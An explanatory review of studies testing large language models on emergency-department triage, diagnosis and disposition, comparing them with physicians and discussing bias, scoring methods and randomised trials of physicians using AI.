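The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so placing a patient two categories away from the nurses' choice counts four times as much as placing them one away.

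| | LLM alone | LLM with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa against the nurses' consensus | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Exact category correct | 54% | 80% |
| Patients rated too urgent | 28.8% | 12.7% |
| Patients rated not urgent enough | 1.7% | 1.3% |

The last two rows use three bands of urgency instead of five categories. The two experienced nurses had a kappa of 0.89 with each other, so the tool agreed with the consensus about as well as they agreed with each other. The tool improved mostly because it stopped exaggerating urgency. An LLM that has never seen the local rules seems to err on the side of caution, which is safe for each patient but doesn't help staff decide whom to see first.

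Wong and Wong also checked the outcomes of the 226 patients they could follow up. Of the 130 who turned out to be seriously ill, the tool had given a high enough priority to 124 and the nurses on duty to 117. The comparison is a little unfair to the nurses, because they had to question and examine patients while others waited, and the tool then worked from the notes the nurses had written.

With 236 patients and a measured accuracy of 80%, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 85%. The paper's interval is much narrower, apparently because it describes how much the result varied when the researchers ran the tool repeatedly on the same patients. The main comparison added guidelines and similar cases at the same time, so it does not show how much each contributed. A model given cases from one hospital could also pick up that hospital's habits, good or bad.

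A model given the right document may still not follow it. Lutz, Teigman and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Anchored Evaluation of Large Language Model Disposition Recommendations for ED Chest Pain*, gave LLMs a hospital's own policy for patients with chest pain. The models' recommendations came closer to the physicians', though never as close as the physicians' were to each other. Their remaining errors shifted from mostly too cautious to not cautious enough, mainly because they chose an observation pathway that the hospital did not have. The researchers recommend restricting a model's answers to the options that exist locally, which would have prevented this error.

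### When the history misleads

A patient's history can be dangerous when it is missing or wrong, but even an accurate one can mislead a physician, depending on how prominent it is.

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 patients who had heart failure in their records and came to US veterans' hospitals short of breath. Heart failure causes breathlessness, but so does a blood clot in the lungs. In about 4% of cases, the triage staff also mentioned heart failure in the short reason for the visit, which the physician would see before meeting the patient.

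When the note mentioned heart failure, physicians were 4.6 percentage points less likely to test for a clot, compared with an overall testing rate of 13.2%. When they did test, they took 15.5 minutes longer. They were also 0.15 percentage points less likely to diagnose a clot in the ED, which is a large difference given that they diagnosed clots there in only 0.23% of all patients.

Triage staff may have mentioned heart failure more often when patients looked like typical heart failure cases, for whom less testing would be reasonable. If so, fewer of those patients should have turned out to have clots. But about the same share of patients were eventually diagnosed with a clot whether or not the note mentioned heart failure, which suggests that physicians were finding some clots later than they could have. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference between the groups, and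 the study does not show that the delays caused deaths.

Physicians in both groups could have found the heart failure in the record, so the main difference was where they saw it. This matters for summaries because any summary has to put something first. A tool that opened with "79-year-old with known heart failure" would put the diagnosis first for every such patient, whereas the triage note mentioned it for one in 25. Even a perfect answer about the dizzy woman's lisinopril carries this risk. Her dizziness began suddenly yesterday, two weeks after the dose went up, and her irregular heartbeat makes a stroke more likely. A physician who is pleased to have found the new dose may not go on to examine her eyes for signs of a stroke.

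A patient's history can also sway LLMs. In *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization* (2026), Jarrett and colleagues used records from Stanford Medicine and from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts to pair patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. They then asked three open-source LLMs which patient should have priority. Given only neutral clinical information, all three models picked the right patient at a rate well above chance, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), a news release from the researchers' university, UT Southwestern.

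The researchers then added a single detail to a patient's summary and asked the models again, testing 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). Describing the patient who would deteriorate as a frequent visitor to the ED turned the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The effect varied a good deal between models. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful change.

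When researchers add a detail to the record of a patient they already know will deteriorate, any drop in that patient's priority is a mistake. The same detail might correctly lower other patients' priority, so these harmful changes alone cannot show the net effect in a full waiting room. Still, a patient's frequent visits were no obvious reason to change a ranking based on how ill the patients were.

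Jarrett's team also compared neutral with stigmatising wording, and the stigmatising version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The published examples differ in substance as well as wording, although Alexander describes the two versions as the same idea in different words. One pair is "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second patient is in more immediate danger from overdose and infection. That makes it more worrying if the models gave such patients lower priority, but it also means tone alone may not explain the difference.

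Emergency staff make similar mistakes. In *Experiences providing care to patients with mental health conditions*, an interview study from a Jerusalem hospital, staff said that psychiatric patients wait longer at triage. One nurse compared frequent visitors to the boy who cried wolf, because "one day they will show up with something real". LLMs learn from text that people wrote, so they have probably picked up some of these attitudes.

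A tool that reads the whole record is also more likely to find stigmatising language than a physician who has time only to skim the latest two or three notes, and a summary may repeat that language at the top. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* searched 15 million notes from a single year for stigmatising terms. The terms appeared in 0.6% of notes but in the records of 3.1% of patients, because one such note is enough to count a patient. Among patients who had been homeless, 15.9% had at least one such note.

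Hiding these details from the software would remove useful information along with the stigma. Noriega and colleagues point out that patients who return to an ED within days are among those at the highest risk of misdiagnosis. A physician would recognise these patients by their number of recent visits. A note such as "second visit in three days, same symptom, no diagnosis yet" gives a reason to look harder, but the same patient can also be described as a "frequent visitor", a label that sometimes moved the sicker patient back in the queue in Jarrett's experiment.

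## Tests of AI against physicians on past emergency cases

Researchers can test an LLM's diagnoses without risk to patients by giving it records of past ED visits. They know how each case turned out, and they can ask physicians to make diagnoses from the same records.

### Seventy-six patients in Boston

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, April 2026) used the records of 76 patients who had come to the ED at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, describes the method in more detail, but its figures differ slightly because it includes 79 patients.

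The researchers chose patients at random from a two-week period, but only from those whom the ED had admitted to a general medical ward or the medical intensive care unit. For each patient, they copied text from the electronic record at three points:

- **Triage:** age, sex, complaint, vital signs, urgency category, the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis.
- **The emergency physician's evaluation:** the history, examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the physician's own reasoning.
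- **Admission:** the ward team's history, examination, assessment and plan.

The researchers gave the unedited text to OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, and to the older GPT-4o, also from OpenAI. Two attending physicians in internal medicine read the same text. Each model and each physician listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers kept the top five from each list.

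Two other internists read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. They then scored each list against that diagnosis on the Bond scale, which runs from 0 (nothing close to the right answer) to 5 (the exact diagnosis). Brodeur and colleagues counted a score of 4 (a very close diagnosis) or 5 as a success. The table shows the share of successful lists, with the number of patients in brackets.

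| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

At triage, o1 succeeded with nine more patients than the better physician, but by admission its lead had shrunk to two. The analysis found statistically significant differences at the first two points but not at admission.

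The test included only 76 patients, so o1's true success rate at triage could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 77%. The physicians' results are an even less certain guide to physicians in general, because only two were tested and their results differed a good deal. At admission, one succeeded on seven more patients than the other, a larger gap than o1's lead over the better physician.

Scorers may mark a list more harshly or more generously if they know a computer wrote it, so the researchers disguised the source. Software extracted the diagnoses from each answer, spelled out abbreviations (such as "PE" for "pulmonary embolism") and arranged them in a plain ranked list. An emergency physician compared 100 disguised lists with the originals and found one error.

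The scorers also guessed whether each list came from a person or an AI. One answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of lists and guessed correctly for 15.2%. The other answered "can't tell" for 94.4% and guessed correctly for 3.1%. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding succeeded. It did for most lists, but if these percentages are shares of all the lists, as they appear to be, about 93% of the first scorer's guesses were right, so that scorer could identify the source of about one list in seven. A bias confined to those lists would have to be very strong to produce the whole gap at triage.

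The Bond scale also ignores the order of the list. In another part of the study, which used published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, an early version of o1 listed the right diagnosis in 78% of cases but put it first in only 52%. For one patient with a rare skin infection, the model put anthrax first and the right infection third, and the list scored 5. Suppose the dizzy woman's final diagnosis was a side effect of her blood-pressure tablet. A list with an inner-ear disorder first and the drug effect fifth would get full marks, although a physician who acted on the first item would treat the wrong condition. The scale favours anyone who lists five plausible conditions, which an LLM can do easily and a physician may not bother to do.

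### Objections to the Boston test

Some news reports said that AI had beaten emergency physicians. Kristen Panthagani replied in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* that the study had not tested any emergency physicians. NPR then issued a correction and changed its headline, according to a comment on her newsletter, You Can Know Things.

Internists seldom diagnose patients from a triage note, so emergency physicians might have done better than they did at triage. By the time of admission, the patients were entering the internists' own wards, and the better internist almost matched o1. The internists' specialty could explain why the gap narrowed, but it could also have narrowed because everyone had more information.

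*Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* compared ChatGPT models with expert physicians on emergency cases. The physicians were right in 92% of the cases and the models in 97% to 99%, but the paper finds no clear evidence that the models are better. Since both scored above 90%, the cases were probably too easy to show who would do better on hard ones.

Nobody in the Boston test saw a patient. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient seems. The comparison therefore removed an advantage physicians normally have and gave o1 the results of examinations other people had done. From the second point onwards, the text also included the treating physician's reasoning, so a reader could sometimes succeed just by agreeing with it.

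Others objected to calling the task a decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, called the press release "too optimistic" for claiming that AI had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The task was to write a second opinion from a patient's record, without managing the patient.

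Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and write that emergency decisions often centre on triage, disposition and immediate management rather than diagnostic accuracy. The emergency physicians' societies made much the same argument against the AHRQ review. A breathless patient may need oxygen and a bed whether the cause is pneumonia or heart failure, so a more accurate list of possible diagnoses at triage might not change the next hour of care.

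A list of possible diagnoses is more useful when it includes a danger that nobody had considered. Another experiment in the paper tested this with 18 teaching cases for which physicians had already agreed on the diagnoses that a clinician must not miss. Given only the triage information, the early version of o1 listed a median of 92% of those diagnoses, which was not significantly better than attending physicians or residents. The model's clearest advantage was therefore not in identifying dangerous diagnoses, which is the part of diagnosis that matters most in an ED.

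Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the paper does not analyse which patients o1 misdiagnosed. They might have been mostly older people, people with unusual symptoms, or people who did not speak English. Twenty-five misses at triage would be too few to establish whether they were.

The value of o1 as a second opinion also depends on whether o1 and the physician were wrong about the same patients. At triage, the better physician missed the diagnosis in 34 patients and o1 missed it in 25. If all 25 were among the 34, o1 would have caught nine of the physician's misses and never been wrong where the physician was right. If the two groups didn't overlap, o1 would have caught all 34 misses but given a poor list of diagnoses for 25 patients whom the physician had diagnosed correctly. Both scenarios are consistent with the same success rates, 67.1% for o1 and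 55.3% for the physician. The more the errors differ, the more the benefit depends on whether physicians can tell a good list from a bad one, which researchers can learn only by having physicians use the AI.

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and newer models had replaced it by the time the paper appeared. Brodeur and colleagues expected those models to do as well or better. o1's 67.1% at triage probably understates what current models could do with the same notes.

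### An agent that orders its own tests

In the Boston test, other people had already questioned the patients and chosen the medical tests. MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) has to do both. It is an AI agent, meaning it takes a series of actions instead of answering once. Jakob Kather's team in Dresden, Germany, described it in *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, published in Nature in June 2026.

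TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes a test of MIRA on more than 500 real emergency cases, recreated in a simulated hospital record system. MIRA first questions a second AI agent, which plays the patient and answers from the real patient's documented history. It then orders blood tests, cultures or scans, reads the results and decides what else it needs. Finally, it gives a diagnosis, prescribes medicines, orders procedures and decides whether to admit the patient. MIRA has 11 tools and more than 85,000 possible actions. A group of physicians worked through cases with the same tools.

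According to the cardiologist Eric Topol's summary in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, MIRA's diagnoses were right in 87.8% of cases, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians.

| | MIRA | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, all conditions | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| Correct diagnosis, pancreatitis | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Correct diagnosis, appendicitis | 100% | 88% |
| Correct procedure ordered | 53.5% | 38.3% |

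MIRA ran on GPT-4o, which o1 outperformed in Boston, so the result does not depend on an especially strong model. Of 468 medicines it ordered, 99.8% suited the condition and were safe given the patient's allergies, kidney function and other drugs.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Xing says that most of MIRA's lead over the physicians came from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis. Both did worst on pneumonia and urinary tract infections, which are much more common reasons to visit an ED, and the gap between them was smallest on those conditions.

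MIRA also ordered about twice as many blood tests as the physicians, and Xing points out that the extra information could explain its higher accuracy. The physicians could have ordered more tests too, but they had learned to be sparing in hospitals, where a blood test takes a nurse's time and may delay a decision by an hour. A simulated test does neither. However, MIRA ordered substantially fewer scans than the physicians. It also admitted more patients.

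The cases covered only eight conditions, and Topol describes their data as clean and complete. Real patients give less orderly information. The dizzy woman, for example, could name only three of her seven medicines, while a virtual patient answering from a complete record could list all seven.

Some of the test material may also have been in the LLM's training data. The cases came from MIMIC-IV, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. MIMIC-IV is a public research database, and GPT-4o's training text may have included papers about its patients. Kather's team checked whether the simulation gave away answers too early and found no leaks in 933 checks, but these checks didn't address what the model learned in training.

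### Why Rao and colleagues found LLMs weak

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the Boston results, which were published two weeks later. Rao and colleagues tested 21 LLMs, which often failed more than 80% of the questions about differential diagnosis. Arya Rao says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that models struggle at the start of a case, "when there isn't much information", but o1 had its largest lead over the Boston physicians at that stage.

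The test used 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each vignette unfolds in stages, with questions about the differential diagnosis, then tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. The models received the next part of the case even after answering earlier questions wrongly. Once they had all the information, they gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time.

Differences between the models explain little of the disagreement, because the 21 models Rao's team tested included o1 itself. The team left optional reasoning settings off, which probably worsened some models' performance.

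The scoring explains much more. The questions asked for every correct option from a list, and an answer failed if it missed any or included a wrong one. Suppose the correct options for the dizzy woman are stroke, inner-ear disorder, drug effect and rhythm disturbance. A model that lists the first three and adds anaemia fails Rao's question because it omits rhythm disturbance and includes a wrong condition. On the Bond scale, the same list scores 5 if her final diagnosis is any of the first three.

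All-or-nothing scoring can give a fairly accurate model a high failure rate. If a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole question right about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fails the other 80%. The study's other figures fit this explanation. Overall accuracy, which appears to give partial credit, was between 81% and 90%, and accuracy on differential diagnosis was only about eight percentage points lower than on questions about tests.

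Rao and colleagues also devised a summary score, PrIME-LLM, that penalises uneven performance. They plot a model's accuracy on five kinds of question as the corners of a pentagon, then divide the pentagon's area by that of a perfect one. This equals multiplying each accuracy by the next one around the pentagon and averaging the five results. A model with 88% accuracy on every kind of question would score 0.88 × 0.88, or 0.77. Grok 4's top score of 0.78 therefore doesn't mean that it got 22% of the questions wrong.

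The two studies also differ in that Brodeur's team compared o1 with physicians, while no physicians took Rao's test, so nobody knows how many of the differential questions they would have passed. Rao and colleagues argue that clinicians keep several possibilities open while LLMs settle too early on one answer. The failure rates cannot show this, because a list fails whether it has one condition too many or only one condition.

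o1 was also least accurate at triage in Boston, where it gave no good answer for a third of the patients. Internists who read the same notes did worse at that stage.

Neither scoring method quite matches what an emergency physician needs. The Bond scale doesn't account for the time spent considering four wrong suggestions, which matters to a physician with eight other patients. Rao's rule gives the same penalty for omitting stroke as for mentioning anaemia unnecessarily.

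### Admissions, scans and antibiotics

Disposition and treatment are closer to an emergency physician's actual decisions. In *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested two early LLMs, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, on three of these decisions at the University of California, San Francisco. They gave the models the history and examination from the emergency physician's note and asked whether the patient should be admitted, have a scan or X-ray, or receive antibiotics. A resident with two years of training answered the same questions for 1,000 visits.

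The table shows how often the models and the resident recommended each type of care for patients who did not receive it.

| | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo | Resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 94% | 75% | 10% |
| Scan or X-ray | 85% | 51% | 29% |
| Antibiotics | 78% | 14% | 17% |

GPT-4-turbo would have admitted 75% of the patients whom the physicians sent home. It missed one of the 238 patients whom they admitted, while the resident missed 87. When the researchers told it to suggest admission only "if absolutely required", it would still have admitted 59% of the patients sent home. GPT-3.5-turbo heavily over-prescribed antibiotics, but GPT-4-turbo was slightly more accurate than the resident on antibiotic prescribing.

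Some newer models recommend admission too often, and others too rarely. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them on 39,375 cases from a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Qwen 3 and DeepSeek v3.1 wrongly recommended admission three to five times as often as they missed an admission. GPT-5 in its Instant mode identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most balanced, agreeing with about 75% of the physicians' decisions to admit and 76% of their decisions not to.

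A model's level of caution therefore seems to depend on the version and the prompt. A hospital would have to measure it for the exact version it planned to use, and again after every update. An overcautious model fills beds, while an undercautious one like GPT-5 Instant could send seriously ill people home.

None of the seven models agreed closely with the Greek physicians about urgency. The highest weighted kappa was 0.47, far below the 0.90 that Wong and Wong reported for their retrieval tool in Hong Kong. The models in the Greek study received no local guidelines or similar cases. Their answers were also usually compared with one physician's decision during a shift rather than a consensus of experienced nurses, so some of the disagreement may be due to physicians' mistakes.

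### Problems with the answer key

In the San Francisco and Thessaloniki studies, researchers treated the physicians' decisions as the correct answers. A model that would have admitted a patient whom the physician wrongly sent home is therefore marked wrong. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the physician's decision may not have been the best one. This kind of test can show that a model behaves like local physicians, but not that it is better than they are.

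Brodeur's team avoided most of this problem by using a final diagnosis based on the whole record. This works best for patients who stayed in hospital, which is one reason to choose them, but most ED patients go home. If a patient with a missed stroke goes home and never returns, the record still shows the wrong diagnosis, and a model that suggests a stroke is scored as wrong. The missed strokes that are most important for a tool to catch are therefore among the hardest cases to include in a test.

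The Boston sample also included only patients ill enough to be admitted, so the test could not measure how often o1 would suggest a dangerous disease in someone with a harmless one. A tool that warned of stroke in every dizzy patient could score well on such a sample, even though nearly all its warnings would be false in an actual emergency department.

The notes also contain part of the answer. A physician who suspects a blood clot in the lungs asks about recent flights and checks for a swollen calf, then records the findings, including negative ones. A later reader can tell from the note what the physician suspected. A model that diagnoses the clot from that note deserves some credit, but it might not have asked about the flight.

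## Randomised experiments in which physicians use AI on written cases

An LLM can outscore physicians on past cases, as o1 did in Boston, yet give little help to a physician who consults it. Randomised experiments on written cases can measure how much it helps. The graders usually do not know which physicians used the model.

### A strong model and a two-point gain

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 American physicians at the end of 2023 for *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Forty-four worked in internal medicine and five in emergency medicine. Half could use GPT-4, through ChatGPT, alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half had only the usual resources. Everyone had an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. The cases had never been public, so they should not have been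 in GPT-4's training data.

For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (interval −4 to 8). The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, with a prompt they had refined beforehand, and its median score was 92%.

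*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that Goh's interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The results for final diagnoses favoured GPT-4 more, with the odds of getting one at least partly right 1.9 times as high in the group that had it (interval 0.9 to 4.0).

The 92% is a score for GPT-4's written answers, not the share of patients it diagnosed correctly. The final diagnosis was worth only 2 of the 19 points for each case, and most of the others were for plausible alternatives and the evidence about them. A physician who already knows the answer may not bother to write out that evidence, which an LLM can do in seconds. The figure also comes from only 18 answers, three for each case.

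Still, the physicians gained almost nothing from a tool that scored far higher than they did. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians did not know how to prompt it well. They had no training and could use GPT-4 as much or as little as they liked, and most used LLMs less than once a month. They may also have anchored on their own first ideas and dismissed correct suggestions. The trial did not test any of these explanations, but later trials changed the interface and the training.

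### A new interface, and training

In *From tool to teammate* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues kept Goh's vignettes and scoring but gave GPT-4 a long set of standing instructions. The model had to analyse the case, list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy physicians took part, nearly all internists. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the software along with the case, and could then revise them.

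Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. No group worked without AI throughout, so the 75% serves as the baseline for both groups.

Each comparison has a weakness. The AI-first group's gain of 9.9 points (interval 4.7 to 15) comes from comparing randomised groups, but physicians in the AI-second group knew that the AI's help was coming and may have put less effort into their first answers. The AI-second group's gain of 6.8 points (interval 4.0 to 9.6) includes any benefit from looking at a case twice. That benefit is probably small, since residents in Monteiro's thesis gained only one point from a second look.

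The trial was too small to show whether the order affected the total score. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher (interval 1.1 to 16). This may have been because the model copied physicians who answered first. In a sample of those cases, the model's analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, even though the researchers had told it to analyse the case before considering the physician's view. When the model had not seen a physician's answer, its analysis matched all three in only 3% of cases.

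A second opinion that repeats the first is of little use, and it could make a physician more confident in a wrong diagnosis. If the dizzy woman's physician enters "inner-ear disorder" when he asks for a second opinion, a model biased towards his answer may leave out stroke. Designers could prevent this by withholding the physician's answer from the model until it has analysed the facts of the case.

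*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team gave 60 physicians training that covered prompting and how to recognise an LLM's mistakes, then gave a random half access to GPT-4o. The training lasted 20 hours, according to LUMS, Qazi's university. The 58 physicians who finished had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (interval 22.8 to 32.2).

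That gain is far larger than Goh's, but the trial can't show that training produced it, because both groups were trained. To test that, researchers would have to compare trained and untrained physicians who all use the model. Other differences could explain much of the gain. The Pakistani physicians without the model scored far lower than the Americans without it, so they had more room to improve. According to Veeva's listing of the trial, the comparison group could use PubMed, a database of medical research, and Google with its AI answers switched off. Physicians who have just spent 20 hours learning to use an LLM may also not try their hardest when they have to work without one.

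GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, but physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases. Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's circumstances that the model seems to have missed. Physicians who copied the model would have raised their average score but done worse on those cases.

### Easy cases and a weak tool

The participants in *Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System* (Ahn, Park and colleagues, 2025) had more relevant experience. All 118 were Korean physicians who had worked in an ED within the previous three years, and 38% specialised in emergency medicine. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, with suggestions from a retrieval-augmented LLM called Ask Avo, or with both the suggestions and the reasons for them. The three vignettes described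 sudden worsening of chronic kidney disease, chronic obstructive lung disease and Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel.

Emergency medicine faculty rated how appropriate each diagnosis was on a scale from 1 to 5. Diagnoses averaged 4.07 from physicians with AI and 3.99 from those without it. Ahn and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.046), but their figures imply that the analysis treated about 1,900 ratings as independent, three for each of 631 diagnoses. Ratings of the same diagnosis tend to be similar, as do ratings of diagnoses made by the same physician, so the uncertainty is larger than reported and the difference may well be due to chance.

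In the trial, physicians working alone already scored nearly 4 out of 5, which left little room for a bigger effect. The researchers had also chosen the three diseases from those the tool's guidelines covered, and faculty had judged all its suggestions acceptable before the trial began. Physicians given the advice did respond to it, since their diagnoses matched the tool's much more often than the unaided group's did. Showing them the reasons for the advice did not significantly change their trust in the tool or their willingness to accept its suggestions.

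The ALLIANCE trial, published as a preprint in August 2026, used much harder cases. Johannes Knitza's team tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM product cleared by European regulators for medical use, with 82 physicians in Germany and Norway. Only about a quarter were rheumatologists, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). The three patients came from published case reports. One was a 61-year-old man with Cogan syndrome, a rare inflammatory disease, who had ringing in the ears, worsening hearing, joint pain, blurred vision and red eyes.

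Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports an experiment in which physicians first answered unaided. Half then consulted the AI tool Prof. Valmed, and the rest could use any resource except an LLM. Physicians' first-choice diagnoses went from 22.2% to 33.3% correct with the tool and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary resources. The tool alone was also right 33.3% of the time, so it was no more accurate than physicians using ordinary resources. Physicians with the tool more often had the right diagnosis among their top three (49.2% against 39.2%), but that difference could be due to chance.

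### Minutes saved and minutes added

ALLIANCE did find that physicians were much faster with Prof. Valmed, averaging 94 seconds per case compared with 206 seconds with ordinary resources, a saving of 112 seconds. At that rate, an emergency physician who consulted such a tool for 20 patients in a shift would save about 37 minutes.

That estimate assumes that the physician would otherwise have searched for information about all 20 patients. Using the tool for a patient they would not have looked up adds 94 seconds. The table shows the net effect of using the tool for all 20 patients, depending on how many the physician would have looked up anyway.

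| Patients the physician would have looked up | Net effect over the shift |
|---|---|
| 20 | Saves 37 minutes |
| 10 | Saves 3 minutes |
| 5 | Adds 14 minutes |
| 0 | Adds 31 minutes |

A physician who used the tool only in place of a search would always save time, but the saving for five patients would be about nine minutes.

The added time could still be worthwhile. In ALLIANCE, physicians' first-choice accuracy rose by 11 percentage points after they used the tool, or about one more correct diagnosis for every nine cases. At 94 seconds per case, that is about 14 minutes per extra correct diagnosis. Most ED patients do not have diseases as obscure as Cogan syndrome, so each extra correct diagnosis would probably take longer in practice. The participants were also given a short, finished description of each patient. In an ED, the physician would have to type one, unless the software could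 read the record.

Other trials have not found the same saving. Goh's physicians took 82 seconds less per case with GPT-4, but the confidence interval runs from 195 seconds less to 31 seconds more. In the Pakistan trial the difference was 6 seconds. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), a trial from Knitza's group, found that students took longer with an LLM (505 seconds per case) than without one (287 seconds). The students with the LLM were also more accurate than both the students without it and the model alone. Perhaps they spent the extra time questioning the model's answers, which would help explain why they were slower and more accurate.

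Even with AI, a typical case took nearly nine minutes in Goh's trial and about ten in the Pakistan trial, partly because physicians had to write out their reasoning. By comparison, attending physicians in the Yale system spent a median of 6.8 minutes per visit on all their work in the patient's record. None of these trials shows how much an LLM would help physicians who had only a minute to consult it.

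### Why the gains differ

Three of the trials used similar scores, so we can estimate what share of the gap between unaided physicians and the model each AI-assisted group closed. The estimates are rough because the scores have wide uncertainty intervals.

| | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | About 10% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | About 80% |
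| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | About 60% |
| LLM-trained physicians in Pakistan | 43% | 71% | About 83% | About 70% |

Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to the interface. GPT-4 alone scored no higher than in Goh's trial, so a stronger model can't explain the difference, and the unaided physicians also scored about the same. Everett's software required every physician to enter the whole case and showed everyone a full analysis, whereas Goh's participants could choose to ask GPT-4 just one narrow question. However, Everett's physicians also used LLMs more often, which may account for some of the gain. About 31% used them less than once a month or never, compared with 58% of Goh's.

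*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested physicians on radiology cases with GPT-4's help and found that the format of its explanations affected the physicians' accuracy. The Korean trial found that showing the software's reasons had no effect on physicians' attitudes, but attitudes may not change even when accuracy does.

A good interface can't make up for a model that gets the answer wrong, as in ALLIANCE. Even when the model is good, it adds little if physicians already know the answer, as in the Korean trial. The largest gain came in Pakistan, where physicians scored poorly on their own and the model scored well.

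The remaining factor is whether physicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a physician alone would be right in 60 and a model in 80. The model would be right in 30 of the 40 cases the physician would miss, and wrong in 10 of the 60 the physician would get right. A physician who accepted 20 of the 30 useful corrections and 5 of the 10 harmful ones would make 75 correct diagnoses, a gain of 15. One who accepted only 8 of the useful corrections and the same 5 harmful ones would make 63, a gain of 3.

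Everett's results allow a rough estimate of this for real physicians. In the AI-second group, 61 of 146 answers already had full marks for the final diagnosis and next steps before the physician saw the AI's analysis. Of the other 85, 52 improved afterwards, so the physicians took a good deal of useful advice. Twelve answers got worse after the physician saw the analysis, nearly all by a single point.

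The type of question may also matter. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on open-ended questions about managing a patient's care, which often have no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, even though the trial used the same product as Goh's at about the same time. A physician who is sure of a diagnosis may see no reason to change it, but can easily add a sensible precaution to a plan. For diagnosis, a 2026 meta-analysis of LLM trials found a real but small average gain in accuracy, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). The gains vary so much between trials that the average is a poor guide to how any particular tool would perform.

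### Effects on cognitive load

These trials reported accuracy, time, confidence and satisfaction, but not cognitive load. In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) searched for studies up to January 2026 that measured workload or burnout with validated questionnaires such as the NASA Task Load Index. None of the 21 studies they found tested diagnostic advice from an LLM. Thirteen concerned software that drafts notes from recorded conversations.

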